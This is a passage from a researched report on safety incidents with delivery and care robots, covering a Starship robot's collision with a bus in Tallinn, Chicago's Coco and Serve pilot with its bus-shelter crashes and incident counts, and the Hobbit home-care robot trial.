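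Tallinn Transport reported that up to nine passengers were injured. Wilkins changed this to "at least nine", while Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, for Estonia's public broadcaster, reported several injured people. Their injuries were apparently not severe. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of incidents with commercial robots, classifies the case as a minor injury.

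Starship did not dispute that its robot had crossed on red. It blamed the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement, and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles. The alignment may have led the robot to detect a green light for cars and treat it as the pedestrian signal. Pepe Aaviksoo, the company's head of operations, said there were many lessons to learn but that "exceptional situations do occur".

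None of the three conditions is unusual by itself. Tallinn is dark for much of the winter, and advertisements light up many city streets. Engineers can put a bright panel next to a traffic light on a test course, but they would have to try many positions and brightnesses to find the combination at this junction. Surveying the real crossings would be more practical. Starship's robots follow mapped routes, so someone could photograph the signals from each waiting point after dark and check whether the software reads them correctly. A similar check could have found the misplaced waiting point in Pittsburgh in 2019, but it would be less reliable in Tallinn because a new advertisement can be brighter than the one it replaces.

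The date may also be relevant, because Estonia had set its clocks back the day before the crash. The sun had set shortly before 6 p.m. the previous Friday but set at about 4:45 on the day of the crash, so the evening rush hour had gone from dusk to full darkness over a weekend. The robots had driven in the dark for years, and the timing may be a coincidence. Still, a company that introduces robots at a junction in summer should not assume that their safety record there will hold in late October.

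### The missing second safeguard

Starship's explanation accounts for the misread signal, but not for the robot driving in front of a bus. A pedestrian who thinks the light is green will usually still stop for a bus that is not slowing down. Starship's robots in Estonia once waited whenever they detected headlights. Either Starship had since relaxed this rule, perhaps to end the standoffs with waiting drivers, or the robot failed to detect the bus. Tallinn Transport says the driver and other road users noticed the robot approaching, which suggests nothing large stood between it and the bus.

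If the robot used its cameras both to read the signal and to detect traffic, glare might have disabled both safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. But the robots also carry radar, which does not depend on light, so glare alone is not a full explanation.

The police were to investigate, but by late November 2026 The Machine Record had linked only press reports to the case and no document from a regulator or court. The explanation of the cause therefore still depends on Starship's own account. The company had good reason to understand the fault, but also a commercial interest in making it sound unusual.

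During its investigation, Starship routed its robots away from the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets, as it had done with push-button crossings. A detour works when the company knows which places are dangerous. Push-button crossings are easy to find on a map, but Starship apparently had no reason to avoid this junction until the crash. Other junctions may have equally confusing lights.

A robot had also collided with a Tallinn bus in April 2020. According to reports summarized by Daily Baltic, it struck the right wheel of a turning route 24 bus, and no one was hurt. The two cases differ because the robot in 2020 ran into the side of the bus and the reports do not mention a red light. But the earlier collision showed that a robot and a bus could end up in each other's path. It is not publicly known whether Starship changed anything in response.

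### What a robot does after a collision

Tallinn Transport and Starship disagree about what happened next. An official of the bus company told the public broadcaster, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The bus company said that leaving without meeting the legal duties of someone involved in a traffic accident may be an offense. Starship replied that the robot, according to its data, moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

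Both accounts could be true if the robot waited beside the road and left before the police arrived. The dispute would then be about how long it should have stayed. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Tallinn Transport's driver was involved and Starship may face a penalty. The bus camera could show where the robot went first, and the robot's data could show when it left and whether a remote operator told it to.

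The offense of leaving the scene fits a robot poorly, because the duty to stay exists mainly so that someone can help the injured and answer questions, and a robot can do neither by itself. Estonia's parliament allowed delivery robots into traffic in June 2017. NJORD Law's *The Estonian start-up Starship Technologies delivery bots were given a green light* explains that the robots could drive without a user present, though not completely autonomously. According to the Estonian version of the article, the control center then had a person for every robot who could see how it was moving. By April 2026, Starship described its robots as operating without active human supervision. If no one was watching when the bus hit the robot, it is hard to see who could have carried out a driver's duties in time.

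Estonian law is clearer about remotely driven taxis. Three months before the bus crash, a Bliq taxi collided with a car in Tallinn while an operator about 15 kilometers away was steering it. No one was hurt. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the law treats such an operator as the driver, fully responsible for the vehicle.

An ordinary collision test ends when the robot stops in time or touches the dummy. In Tempe, however, the most alarming part came after the first contact, when the robot reversed toward a woman on the ground. To test for this, engineers would have to leave the dummy where it fell and let the robot carry on. They would also have to check whether the robot detects that it has hit someone. Detecting a collision may be hard, because a robot that drives over curbs and broken paving gets jolted all day.

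It is also unclear what a robot should do after a collision. A robot that always freezes would have stayed in the road in Tallinn, where the next car might have swerved or braked for it, but one that always drives to the side might run into a person lying next to it. The best compromise seems to be for the robot to stop and let a remote operator look around before it moves again, provided that an operator is available within seconds and the cameras still work.

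### Harm without contact

The bus passengers were hurt when the driver braked for a robot, which never touched them. When a bus brakes, passengers who are not holding on keep moving at its earlier speed. Under hard braking of 5 meters per second squared, they are moving at 2.5 meters per second (9 kilometers per hour) relative to the floor after half a second. This speed does not depend on the weight of whatever made the driver brake.

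That weakens the common argument that small delivery robots are too light and slow to do much damage. A 35-kilogram robot moving at 6 kilometers per hour has a kinetic energy of about 49 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram bag dropped from one meter. But when a 70-kilogram person falls from standing, the middle of the body drops about 80 centimeters, which releases roughly 550 joules. Most of the energy in such an accident comes from the fall, even when the robot touches the person. If the robot did fracture Perez's spine, it probably did so by making her fall. Limits on weight and speed do not soften a fall, but they are still worthwhile because they soften a direct blow and give people more time to react.

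The passengers might have been better off if the driver had braked gently and hit the robot. But no one could expect a driver to work that out in a second or two in the dark, when something low that might be a child or a dog has just moved into the road. Anyone assessing the robot's safety therefore has to assume that drivers will brake for it or swerve.

The encounters in Pittsburgh with the dog owner and with Emily Ackerman were earlier signs of such indirect harm. Developers could look for it safely in simulation by recording how hard every other vehicle brakes and how far pedestrians and cyclists swerve, as well as what the robot hits. On real streets, bus companies that log sudden braking could compare the times and places with the robots' routes. Some of the braking would have nothing to do with robots, so they would also need figures for the same streets before the robots came.

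### Other injuries and the missing count

If Tempe and Tallinn were the only cases in which Starship's robots hurt anyone in some 10 million deliveries, the rate would be about one injury event per 5 million deliveries. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as one in 1.6 million at 95 percent confidence. If the public learns of only one event in ten, that upper limit rises to one in 160,000. Counting people instead of events could give a higher rate, because the Tallinn crash alone may account for nine of the ten people hurt.

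There is little reason to assume that the public record is complete. In Jersey City, a cyclist is suing over a collision with a robot from Avride, which also delivers for Uber. News 12 New York cites the view that this may be the first report of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone, although Perez alleges a spinal fracture from 2023. Avride declined to comment but said that its robots follow traffic laws.

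Reports from Los Angeles are harder to assess. *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, links Serve and Coco robots to injuries, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone. But the entry's summary was written by AI, and the explanation below it describes humanoid robots that have not yet harmed anyone. The entry may combine several articles, and the cyclist could be the one from Jersey City. Without a police report, court filing or named witness, the entry justifies further investigation but does not establish that the injury occurred.

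Less serious collisions may not reach any official record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Avride robot bumped into a woman one evening. The robot weighs about 150 pounds (68 kilograms), nearly twice as much as Starship's, and she worried about the children, older people and people with limited mobility in her neighborhood. She called around to find out which government agency tracks such complaints. No federal agency does, so the job falls to states and to cities such as Chicago, which has its own rules on reporting injuries.

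## Delivery robots in Chicago, 2024 to 2026

Chicago requires delivery-robot companies to report injuries as a condition of their permits. The city has also had a public complaint line for the robots since December 2025, and a residents' group that wants the program paused collects its own reports. These three records give very different impressions of the robots.

### From a campus trial to a hundred robots

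The pilot began with a request from the University of Illinois Chicago, which had tested Starship's robots on its campus for more than a year when it asked the city to let them into the surrounding streets, according to the trade publication Grocery Dive. In July 2022, Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed opening the sidewalks to any company with a permit. Her office's press release, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (City of Chicago, 2022), describes a "small-scale two-year pilot program". The transportation commissioner, Gia Biagi, wanted to know whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The release does not specify how many injuries, complaints or avoided car trips would answer her question.

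The city council approved the pilot that year, but Coco Robotics did not start until December 2024. Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024) reports that it began in three areas just west of downtown. Its permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025, after six months of deliveries. McDevitt's *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* (2025) explains that the city does not normally renew these two-year permits but wanted more time to test Coco's business. The pilot now ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. The renewal ordinance also proposed letting the robots carry advertising, which would give a company a reason to keep them on busy sidewalks even when they had nothing to deliver.

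Serve Robotics followed in September 2025, with more than 100 restaurants in 14 neighborhoods. Chicago Sun-Times' *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026) reported that Serve and Coco had 50 robots each in February. In March, WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) reported that Serve was sending out about 75 a day. But a news article in May put the total for both companies at about 100. Serve's fleet may have grown while Coco's shrank, or the reporters may have counted differently.

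According to WBEZ, a remote operator always watches each Coco robot, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves and call on people when necessary. In March 2026, a robot from each company made nearly the same mistake.

### Two bus shelters in three days

On Sunday, March 22, a Serve robot smashed through a glass panel of a bus shelter in West Town. On Tuesday, a Coco robot did the same about two miles away, at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. Nobody reported an injury. A construction company's security camera recorded the first crash, and passers-by filmed the aftermath. By Tuesday afternoon, one video had 3.6 million views, according to Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass*.

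In the security footage, as Futurism describes it, the robot first drove around a glass panel with an advertisement on it, then swerved back into the shelter and hit a panel without one. This comes close to a controlled experiment, because the robot, the shelter and the light were the same and the main difference was that one panel was opaque. After the collision, the robot jerked back and forth to shake off the glass, which scattered more of it over the sidewalk.

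Both companies eventually explained what had happened in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three internal sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's own video. Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, blamed "a combination of environmental conditions and operator judgment": muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator had decided to drive through the shelter to get around one of its posts.

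Both robots crashed in daylight under a cloudy sky. Chicago has many such days, so a robot that can't operate reliably in these conditions will often have trouble. The article gives the time of the first crash as about 4 p.m. and the second as about 8:30 a.m., but the two times are probably swapped. The head of the construction company said the first crash happened in the morning, and the AI Incident Database quotes a local news site that puts the second at about 4 p.m.

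Hansen also said that the Coco crash "was not a sensor malfunction". This fits his account if the sensors worked as designed but the design could not handle clear glass. The operator was meant to catch such problems but saw the street only through the robot's cameras, and so probably could not see glass that the cameras missed. But people, unlike the software, know that bus shelters have walls, so an operator who could see the posts might have guessed that there was glass between them.

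Josh Robertson, who started the petition against the robots, worried about what would have happened to a person behind the glass. Sensors that can detect objects through a pane can also detect a person behind it, so the robot would probably have stopped for someone directly in its way. Someone sitting just to one side would have had less protection, because the robot would have had nobody in its path to stop for and the glass would have fallen next to them.

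### Why three sensors can miss the same pane

Kashani described Serve's safeguards as "Swiss cheese", a metaphor from accident research in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. He said when one sensor fails, the others usually catch the failure, and that it was unusual for all three to fail.

Suppose that each of three sensors misses 1 obstacle in 100. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the others no more likely, we can multiply the probabilities:

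0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

All three would then miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But suppose that 1 obstacle in 1,000 is clean glass, and that each sensor misses clean glass nine times out of ten. If each sensor misses 0.91 percent of all other obstacles, its overall rate is still 1 in 100, so a test of each sensor by itself would give the same result as before. The probability that all three miss the same obstacle is now

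0.001 × 0.9³ + 0.999 × 0.0091³ ≈ 0.00073

or about 1 in 1,400. That is some 730 times the rate for independent errors, and nearly all of it comes from the first term, the glass. The numbers are invented, but they show how safeguards that look excellent on paper can be much weaker in practice. The result is a common-cause failure, like the one that glare may have produced in Tallinn.

Glass could plausibly have made all three sensors fail, because many sensors depend on light. Clean glass lets most light through and reflects much of the rest like a mirror, usually away from the sensor. A camera records the street behind the pane, and a laser measures the distance to objects there. Kashani did not say which three sensors failed, but if they all used light, they shared this weakness.

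Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, suspected that changing light and reflections had contributed to the crashes, though he said it was hard to know. He said dirt and snow make a shelter's glass easier to detect in winter, until rain washes it clean. The weather would help explain why robots from two companies crashed within three days of each other after months without a similar crash. But rain also washes shelters in the fall, and Coco's robots had already operated through one Chicago spring.

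The route probably mattered as well. According to the city, both robots first hit the glass from inside the shelter. Driving past a shelter doesn't test whether a robot can detect the panes, so the weakness may have been there all along without causing a crash.

A different kind of sensor would help more than another one of the same kind. In the example above, a fourth sensor that also missed nine panes out of ten would reduce the combined rate only from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 1,500. A sensor that used sound and missed only one pane in ten would reduce it to about 1 in 14,000. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor because sound does not pass through glass as light does. Starship's robots already carry ultrasonic sensors. But a smooth pane can deflect sound just as it deflects light, so a robot approaching at a shallow angle might detect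 no echo.

Kumar called such failures "edge cases", situations that developers and simulations haven't yet modeled. That fits many of the surprises a robot meets on a sidewalk, but bus shelters are common, and engineers have long known that robots have trouble with glass. It would have been easy to put a clean pane on a test course. With the invented numbers above, a robot would fail to see the pane on about 73 percent of approaches, so a few runs would reveal the problem. With randomly chosen obstacles, engineers would need to test about 1,400, on average, to see one such failure. Neither company has published its tests, so they may have tried glass and found that the robots usually coped.

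### Fixes for bus shelters

Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. At half the speed, a robot has a quarter of the kinetic energy and might hit a pane without breaking it, although slowing down does not make the glass easier to detect.

Coco told its remote operators never to drive through a bus shelter, "regardless of perceived visibility", and gave them more training. The rule is sensible because it works even when the operator can't see the glass. But it depends on operators following it, and Coco plans to need fewer of them. A month before the crash, Jones reported that the company's next robot would drive without remote operators and could reach 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. That robot's software would have to include the rule. At 13 miles per hour, a robot also has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 5 miles per hour, the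 top speed of Coco's robots on Chicago's sidewalks.

Both fixes are as narrow as Starship's detour around the junction in Tallinn. They apply to one type of structure, although shops, offices and building entrances also have clear glass.

Some people on social media suspected Coco's new positioning system, which the company had announced less than two weeks before the crashes. The system was trained partly on images collected by players of the game *Pokémon Go*. Coco told Popular Science that the crash had nothing to do with the robot's estimate of its location. Its later explanation supports this, because a robot can follow an operator's instruction to drive into glass even when its location estimate is accurate.

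### A handful of incidents or more than a thousand

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, when their robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, which carries a *Chicago Tribune* article. Robertson's petition, which has an optional field for describing incidents, had received over 350 entries by December 8 of that year, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*. The number kept growing:

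| Date of report | Signatures | Entries in the incident field |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2025 | More than 2,350 | More than 350 |
| February 12, 2026 | More than 3,400 | About 850 |
| February 17, 2026 | More than 3,600 | More than 900 |
| May 4, 2026 | More than 4,300 | More than 1,000 |

If a "handful" means five, the companies reported one incident for every 6,000 miles. Dividing the first 350 entries by the same mileage gives one for every 86 miles, or 70 times as many. But neither figure is a real incident rate, because the two counts cover different things and the mileage doesn't closely match either count.

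The companies' count is probably too low. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that their permits require them to disclose injuries, and that the most common complaint in the petition was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. A company can comply without reporting obstructions. It may also be unaware of many incidents, since a robot doesn't necessarily record that someone stepped into the street to get around it.

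The petition's count has the opposite problem. No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025), the petition's own page, states that only some entries describe collisions, blocked paths or accessibility problems, while others express concern about surveillance. Several people can describe the same event, the event can be from any date, and everyone who submits an entry does so on a page that asks the city to pause the program. The reports may still be true. Some mention people with wheelchairs, walkers or crutches. In a few, people say that robots got in the way of emergency vehicles, and the city ought to investigate those claims even if only one is true.

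The timing of the entries also suggests that they do not track incidents closely. About 500 arrived in the nine weeks before February 12, but apparently only about 100 in the eleven weeks after February 17, which included both bus-shelter crashes. Snow may explain part of the winter peak, since the robots got stuck in it. But newspapers and television stations also covered the petition most in December and February, and publicity prompts more people to report incidents.

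Mileage, like the trip counts in the four-city pilots, is a poor measure of how many people a robot encounters, because it may pass dozens of them on a single block outside a popular restaurant.

Accounts of a single injury can also conflict. A 33-year-old man told the *Tribune* that he had tripped over a Serve robot while hurrying for a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said that he "simply walked away" without visible marks, but that the company later processed a claim for him. CBS News interviewed Anthony Jonas, who also needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. He may be the same man, in which case a count of news reports would record one injury as two. The flag was meant to make the robot easier to see. An engineer testing collisions would naturally look at the front of the robot, and could easily overlook the danger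 of a flagpole to somebody falling over the robot.

The companies' reports also include harm to robots. City records show that a Coco robot was "recovered" from a canal in July 2025 and that three Serve robots were "flipped" in December. People have abused robots since the DustBot team's demonstration in South Korea, so a city should count these cases, but separately from injuries to people.

### What the complaint line adds

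In December 2025, the city added a category for delivery robots to 311, its line for non-emergency requests. Residents can now report problems there instead of to the companies or through the petition, and doing so should take less effort. The woman a robot bumped into in Philadelphia told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she had made about ten phone calls over half a day to report it. Few people would do that for a scratch, so a system that requires this much effort will mostly collect reports of serious injuries, and will miss some of those.

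But the line opened a year after Coco's robots arrived and three months after Serve's, so it can't show whether conditions had improved or worsened before then. A rise in complaints might also mean only that more people had heard of the line. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) found that departments do not classify duplicate complaints consistently, so fifty reports of the same blocked sidewalk could appear in the statistics as one problem or fifty.

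The line would be most useful in combination with the monthly reports that the companies send to the city. Suppose that in one year the companies report 10 collisions, the line receives 40 that officials can confirm, and 4 collisions appear on both lists. The companies then reported only 4 of the 40 collisions that residents knew about, or one in ten. If they reported the same share of all collisions, there were about 100:

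(10 × 40) / 4 = 100

Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a collision more likely to be on the other. In practice, serious collisions are more likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method would still give the city a better idea of the total than either list alone, although officials would have to match the reports by time and place.

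### Several robots at once

On the morning of August 31, 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking a sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the error made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station for the day. Coco apologized for the inconvenience. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents expressing frustration with sidewalk traffic jams.

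Each robot may have worked correctly and followed its new route. The trouble arose because several changed course together, so this was also a common-cause failure of a sort, with one error affecting many machines. A trial with a single robot could not have revealed the problem, and neither could the Pittsburgh pilot, which never had more than three robots out at once. A simulation of the whole group leaving the station might have revealed it. Coco did not make clear in its short explanation whether the error was in the software or in a person's instruction, so it is hard to say what the company should have tested.

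Robots also gather when nothing has gone wrong. In *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025), a man in Lincoln Park describes several robots waiting outside a restaurant and taking up much of the sidewalk. A hundred robots are few for a city the size of Chicago, but they cluster near restaurants at mealtimes, when those sidewalks are likely to be busy already. A limit on how many robots may wait on one block would reduce this crowding more than a limit on the number in the city, which would do little.

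### A ward that said no

Chicago's alderpersons (city council members) had begun asking residents about the robots before the crashes. Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the Northwest Side, held a virtual meeting with both companies on February 2, 2026, and then surveyed residents about letting the robots into more of the ward. He announced in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (1st Ward Newsletter, 2026) that 83.7 percent of respondents from the ward strongly disagreed with an expansion and that neither company would get one. La Spata let Coco keep the small area where it already operated, although Popular Science called his decision a temporary ban.

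The survey received roughly 500 responses, according to Futurism, so about 420 people were strongly opposed. A Chicago ward has more than 50,000 residents, and those who dislike the robots had more reason to respond than those who hardly notice them, so the survey does not show that five out of six residents are opposed. Still, several hundred people cared enough to object, and supporters did not respond in similar numbers. An elected official can reasonably take that into account.

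Alderman Bill Conway, whose West Side ward was among the first to have the robots, told Axios in December 2025 that his office had received only a handful of questions about them. His constituents may have become used to the robots or had fewer problems on their sidewalks. They may also have had complaints but not thought to tell him, whereas La Spata received hundreds of responses partly because he asked for them.

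A short trial would have missed how one resident's view of the robots changed. Ainsley Harris of Lincoln Park told the *Sun-Times* that she had found Coco's robots "kind of cute" at first. She began to sour on them as more appeared on her neighborhood's narrow sidewalks, where she walks with a stroller, a dog and a child on a bicycle.

### Faces, hands and video

On October 9, 2026, two customers filed proposed class-action lawsuits, one against Coco and one against Serve. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that the customers allege the robots scan people's faces and hands as people collect their food, and that the companies keep the data to train AI and share it with others. The suit against Coco names OpenAI as a recipient, and the suit against Serve alleges that the company licenses video and laser data to third parties.

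The suits rely on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to give written notice and obtain written consent before it collects scans of face or hand geometry. Damages are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so losing a class action with thousands of members could be expensive.

Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says that it has not collected any biometric data in Chicago. Serve says that it does not use its data to identify people and that its systems are not designed to create biometric profiles. Serve's statement is more open to dispute, because a court might find that the law covers a three-dimensional scan of a face even if the company does not try to identify the person.

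CBS News reported in 2025 that each Coco robot has five cameras that are always on, and that the company's website described a "massive and growing" collection of video for developing autonomous navigation. The lawsuits allege that the robots also scan people on the sidewalk, who have no opportunity to agree to this in an app as a customer could.

The companies could have considered this problem before the first delivery, since the law was already 16 years old and the robots' cameras are conspicuous. A closed-course test would not have revealed it, because engineers and paid participants can sign consent forms.

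A city also has reasons to want the recordings. Coco and Serve both say they review video when someone reports a safety problem, and Serve used the robot's footage to explain the crash in West Town. San José had no such video because it forbade its robots to record. As a compromise, companies could delete routine footage quickly and keep only the minutes around a reported incident, but then they would have less material for training their software.

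### Low speed and fewer cars

The companies' main argument for the robots is that they replace cars, which are more dangerous. A Serve spokesperson told Axios that 2-ton cars handle about 90 percent of short-distance deliveries, and another representative told Jordan that a robot carries 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. The exact ratio depends on the weights and speeds assumed, but the difference is enormous. A restaurant worker told Jordan that a robot had "rammed straight into the back" of her leg, a collision that would have been far worse with a car.

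However, a robot's low energy does little to protect a person who falls, as happened in Tempe and Tallinn. The man who needed stitches may have tripped over a robot that was hardly moving.

Coco also says that before the bus-shelter crash, its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries without hitting "a structure like this". Most of those miles must have been in other cities, because the two companies' robots together drove fewer than 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. The record is good evidence about Chicago only if those cities have similar streets and weather. It also covers only collisions with structures like a bus shelter, so it would not include a robot that ended up in a canal.

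It is harder to say whether the robots reduce traffic, which Biagi wanted to know in 2022. Kashani told a reporter, in an article reposted by GRASP Lab, that each robot delivery saves a car trip. That is true only if a car would otherwise have brought the order. Some Chicago couriers ride bicycles, and some customers would have walked to the restaurant or cooked. When Coco launched in the city, its co-founder Zach Rash told Axios that the robots would complement human drivers, not replace them. If he was right, some robot deliveries were made in addition to the car trips. The city could use data from the delivery apps to compare how similar orders were delivered before and after the robots arrived.

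Mayor Brandon Johnson defended the pilot three days after the first crash. He said it was "serving its purpose" and gave the city a chance to see what worked and what needed to improve. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) also quotes him as saying there was "clearly a need" for such deliveries.

The mayor's view has some merit. The crashes revealed a weakness without hurting anyone, both companies agreed to pay for the glass, and each changed how its robots behave around bus shelters. But a pane on a test course could have revealed the problem with clear glass at less expense than two broken shelters. A pilot can also show what works only if someone measures the results. The city's transportation department says it reviews the companies' monthly reports. Robertson's petition asks officials to release their findings on safety and accessibility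 and discuss them at a public hearing, which would let residents check the mayor's claim.

In early December 2026, Serve expanded to Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, three South Side neighborhoods where it can reach more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Neither Serve nor Coco had operated on the South Side in February. By the time the pilot is due to end in May 2027, these neighborhoods will have had the robots for about six months, no longer than the first neighborhoods had Coco's robots before its permit came up for renewal.

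## Care robots in private homes and care facilities

A care robot in a private home is around one person day and night, with that person's agreement, whereas most people who meet a delivery robot are near it for a few seconds. The best-documented trial of a home care robot involved Hobbit, which a European research project developed to help older people keep living at home. Hobbit had wheels, a head with a depth camera, a touchscreen and one arm. Between April and August 2015, the project placed five Hobbit robots in the homes of 18 people in Austria, Greece and Sweden, for about three weeks each.

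*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023), a dissertation by one of the developers, describes this trial as the first in which an autonomous robot that could handle objects spent weeks in older people's homes. The users were between 75 and 90 and lived alone, and 16 were women. All had fallen in the previous two years or worried about falling.

### What Hobbit could do

Most of Hobbit's functions related to falls. If the user pointed at an object on the floor, the robot would drive to it, work out how to grip it and put it on a tray. It could also learn what an object looked like by filming it on a small turntable, and later search the home for it. It carried things, delivered reminders, led exercises, and played music and games.

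If three hours passed without contact, Hobbit went from room to room looking for the user. If it got no answer, it called out every five minutes for 15 minutes and then phoned a relative or another emergency contact. It also started this emergency routine when its sensors detected someone falling or lying on the floor, or when the user crossed their hands in front of it.

Users could give commands by touch, speech or gesture, or press one of several wireless buttons to call the robot. They had no schedule to follow and could use any function at any time.

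### Which functions worked

The team judged each function day by day from its own checks during visits, the users' phone calls about problems, and the robot's logs. The counts for some of the functions, over the 268 days on which the robots were in use, are as follows:

| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing music and other audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
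| Coming when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Going to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Handling emergencies | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Following the user | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Learning a new object | 28 | 211 | 29 |
| Delivering reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Picking up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |

These figures leave out the days when users were learning to use the robot and another 75 days, a fifth of the whole trial, when it was switched off. Bajones gives higher rates for picking up objects, between 20 and 23 percent, because he counts a partly working day as half a working one. Fetching an object the robot had learned apparently did not work fully on any day. The command to stop the robot failed completely or partly on 60 days, more than one in five, which is worrying for a robot in the home of someone unsteady on their feet.

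Users told Hobbit to pick something up 592 times, and 543 of these commands were cancelled. One Austrian user gave almost half of the 592 commands. The software recorded a cancellation when a user gave up, but also whenever a new command or a false alarm interrupted the old one. It recorded a command as completed once the procedure had finished, whether or not the robot had picked anything up. Most of the Swedish users already owned a hand-held gripper, so the robot's slow and unreliable arm offered them little.

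Navigation was much better. Vincze and Bajones, in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, report a success rate of 98 percent, which users found acceptable. This seems to conflict with the table, where going to a chosen place worked fully on only 68 percent of days, but both figures may be right. Users told the robot to come, go somewhere or return to its charger about 21 times per day of use. If each trip succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all 21 succeed is

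0.98²¹ ≈ 0.65

so about one day in three would include a failure. This is only a rough estimate, because users canceled many of the trips. It does show how a robot can do well in a laboratory and still annoy its owner. A test session with five trips would pass without a failure nine times out of ten.

### Two false alarms a day

Hobbit started its emergency routine 555 times and users started it 94 times, but none of these was a real emergency. The robots raised about two false alarms per day of use. Bajones traces them to the fall detector and to the exercise program, during which the software often mistook an arm movement for the emergency gesture. Emergencies had priority over everything else, so a false alarm could shut down a game the user was playing.

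Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, warn that staff may disable even a technically capable system if its alerts disrupt their work. They recommend measuring false alarms per day as well as accuracy. A daughter might also stop answering calls from her mother's robot if several a week are mistaken.

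The team had tested the fall detector in the laboratory with people lying on the floor. Such tests show whether the robot detects a fall, but measuring false alarms requires long periods of ordinary life in which nobody falls. At two false alarms a day, spread evenly, an hour of testing has only about an 8 percent chance of producing one. The problem with the exercise program would have been easier to find, because someone only had to do the exercises while the emergency gesture was switched on.

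Nobody had an emergency during the trials, so the trials could not show how many real falls the robot would have missed. This is a large gap in the evidence for a robot whose most important job was to get help after a fall, and even a much longer trial with 18 people might not have filled it.

### Thresholds, furniture and habits

The project turned down homes with stairs, high doorsteps, carpets that could not be removed or pets that roamed freely. In the homes it accepted, the team removed some carpets, cables, mirrors and furniture and laid ramps over thresholds, much as the organizers in Peccioli had marked a lane for DustCart. The robot was 56 centimeters wide and still had only 7 centimeters to spare on each side in some Swedish doorways, which measured 70 centimeters.

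Vincze and Bajones argue that studies in laboratories, care facilities and specially built homes do not address such practical problems at all. A laboratory could easily include a narrow doorway and a threshold, but somebody would have to measure real homes first. A home that keeps changing is harder to imitate. In Sweden, narrow corridors and furniture that users had moved or added could make the robot lose track of its position and run into things, and a team member then had to reset it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also count changes in light during the day among the main difficulties for robots in private homes.

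Some faults mattered only because people lived with the robot. Its screen was too bright for a bedroom at night, its fan was loud, and it warmed the room in midsummer. Engineers who worked beside it during the day could have measured all of this but had little reason to see these as problems.

Daily habits caused less obvious problems. Hobbit had a break button for when the user went out or to bed, which also suspended its patrols. Swedish users often pressed it just to send the robot back to its charger, then complained that patrols and reminders rarely worked. The software was working as designed, but nothing on the screen showed that the button was the cause. Some users also asked Hobbit to bring them things they had never taught it to recognize.

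The robot also often mistook a user's hand reaching for the touchscreen for the "come closer" gesture, so it received two contradictory commands at once. The team found this problem in the logs and later reproduced it in the laboratory. They could have discovered it there first by having a few people use the touchscreen while gesture recognition was running. Bajones suggests having the robot wait up to 0.2 seconds before acting on a gesture made close to it, in case a touch follows.

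Vincze and Bajones report that only one user ended the trial early. The robot had twice left its docking station for no apparent reason, and after the second time the user no longer felt safe. Unexpected movement was frightening even when it did no harm, while a failure to pick something up was disappointing. Another user said of Hobbit, "I do not always understand what it is doing."

### What a script leaves out

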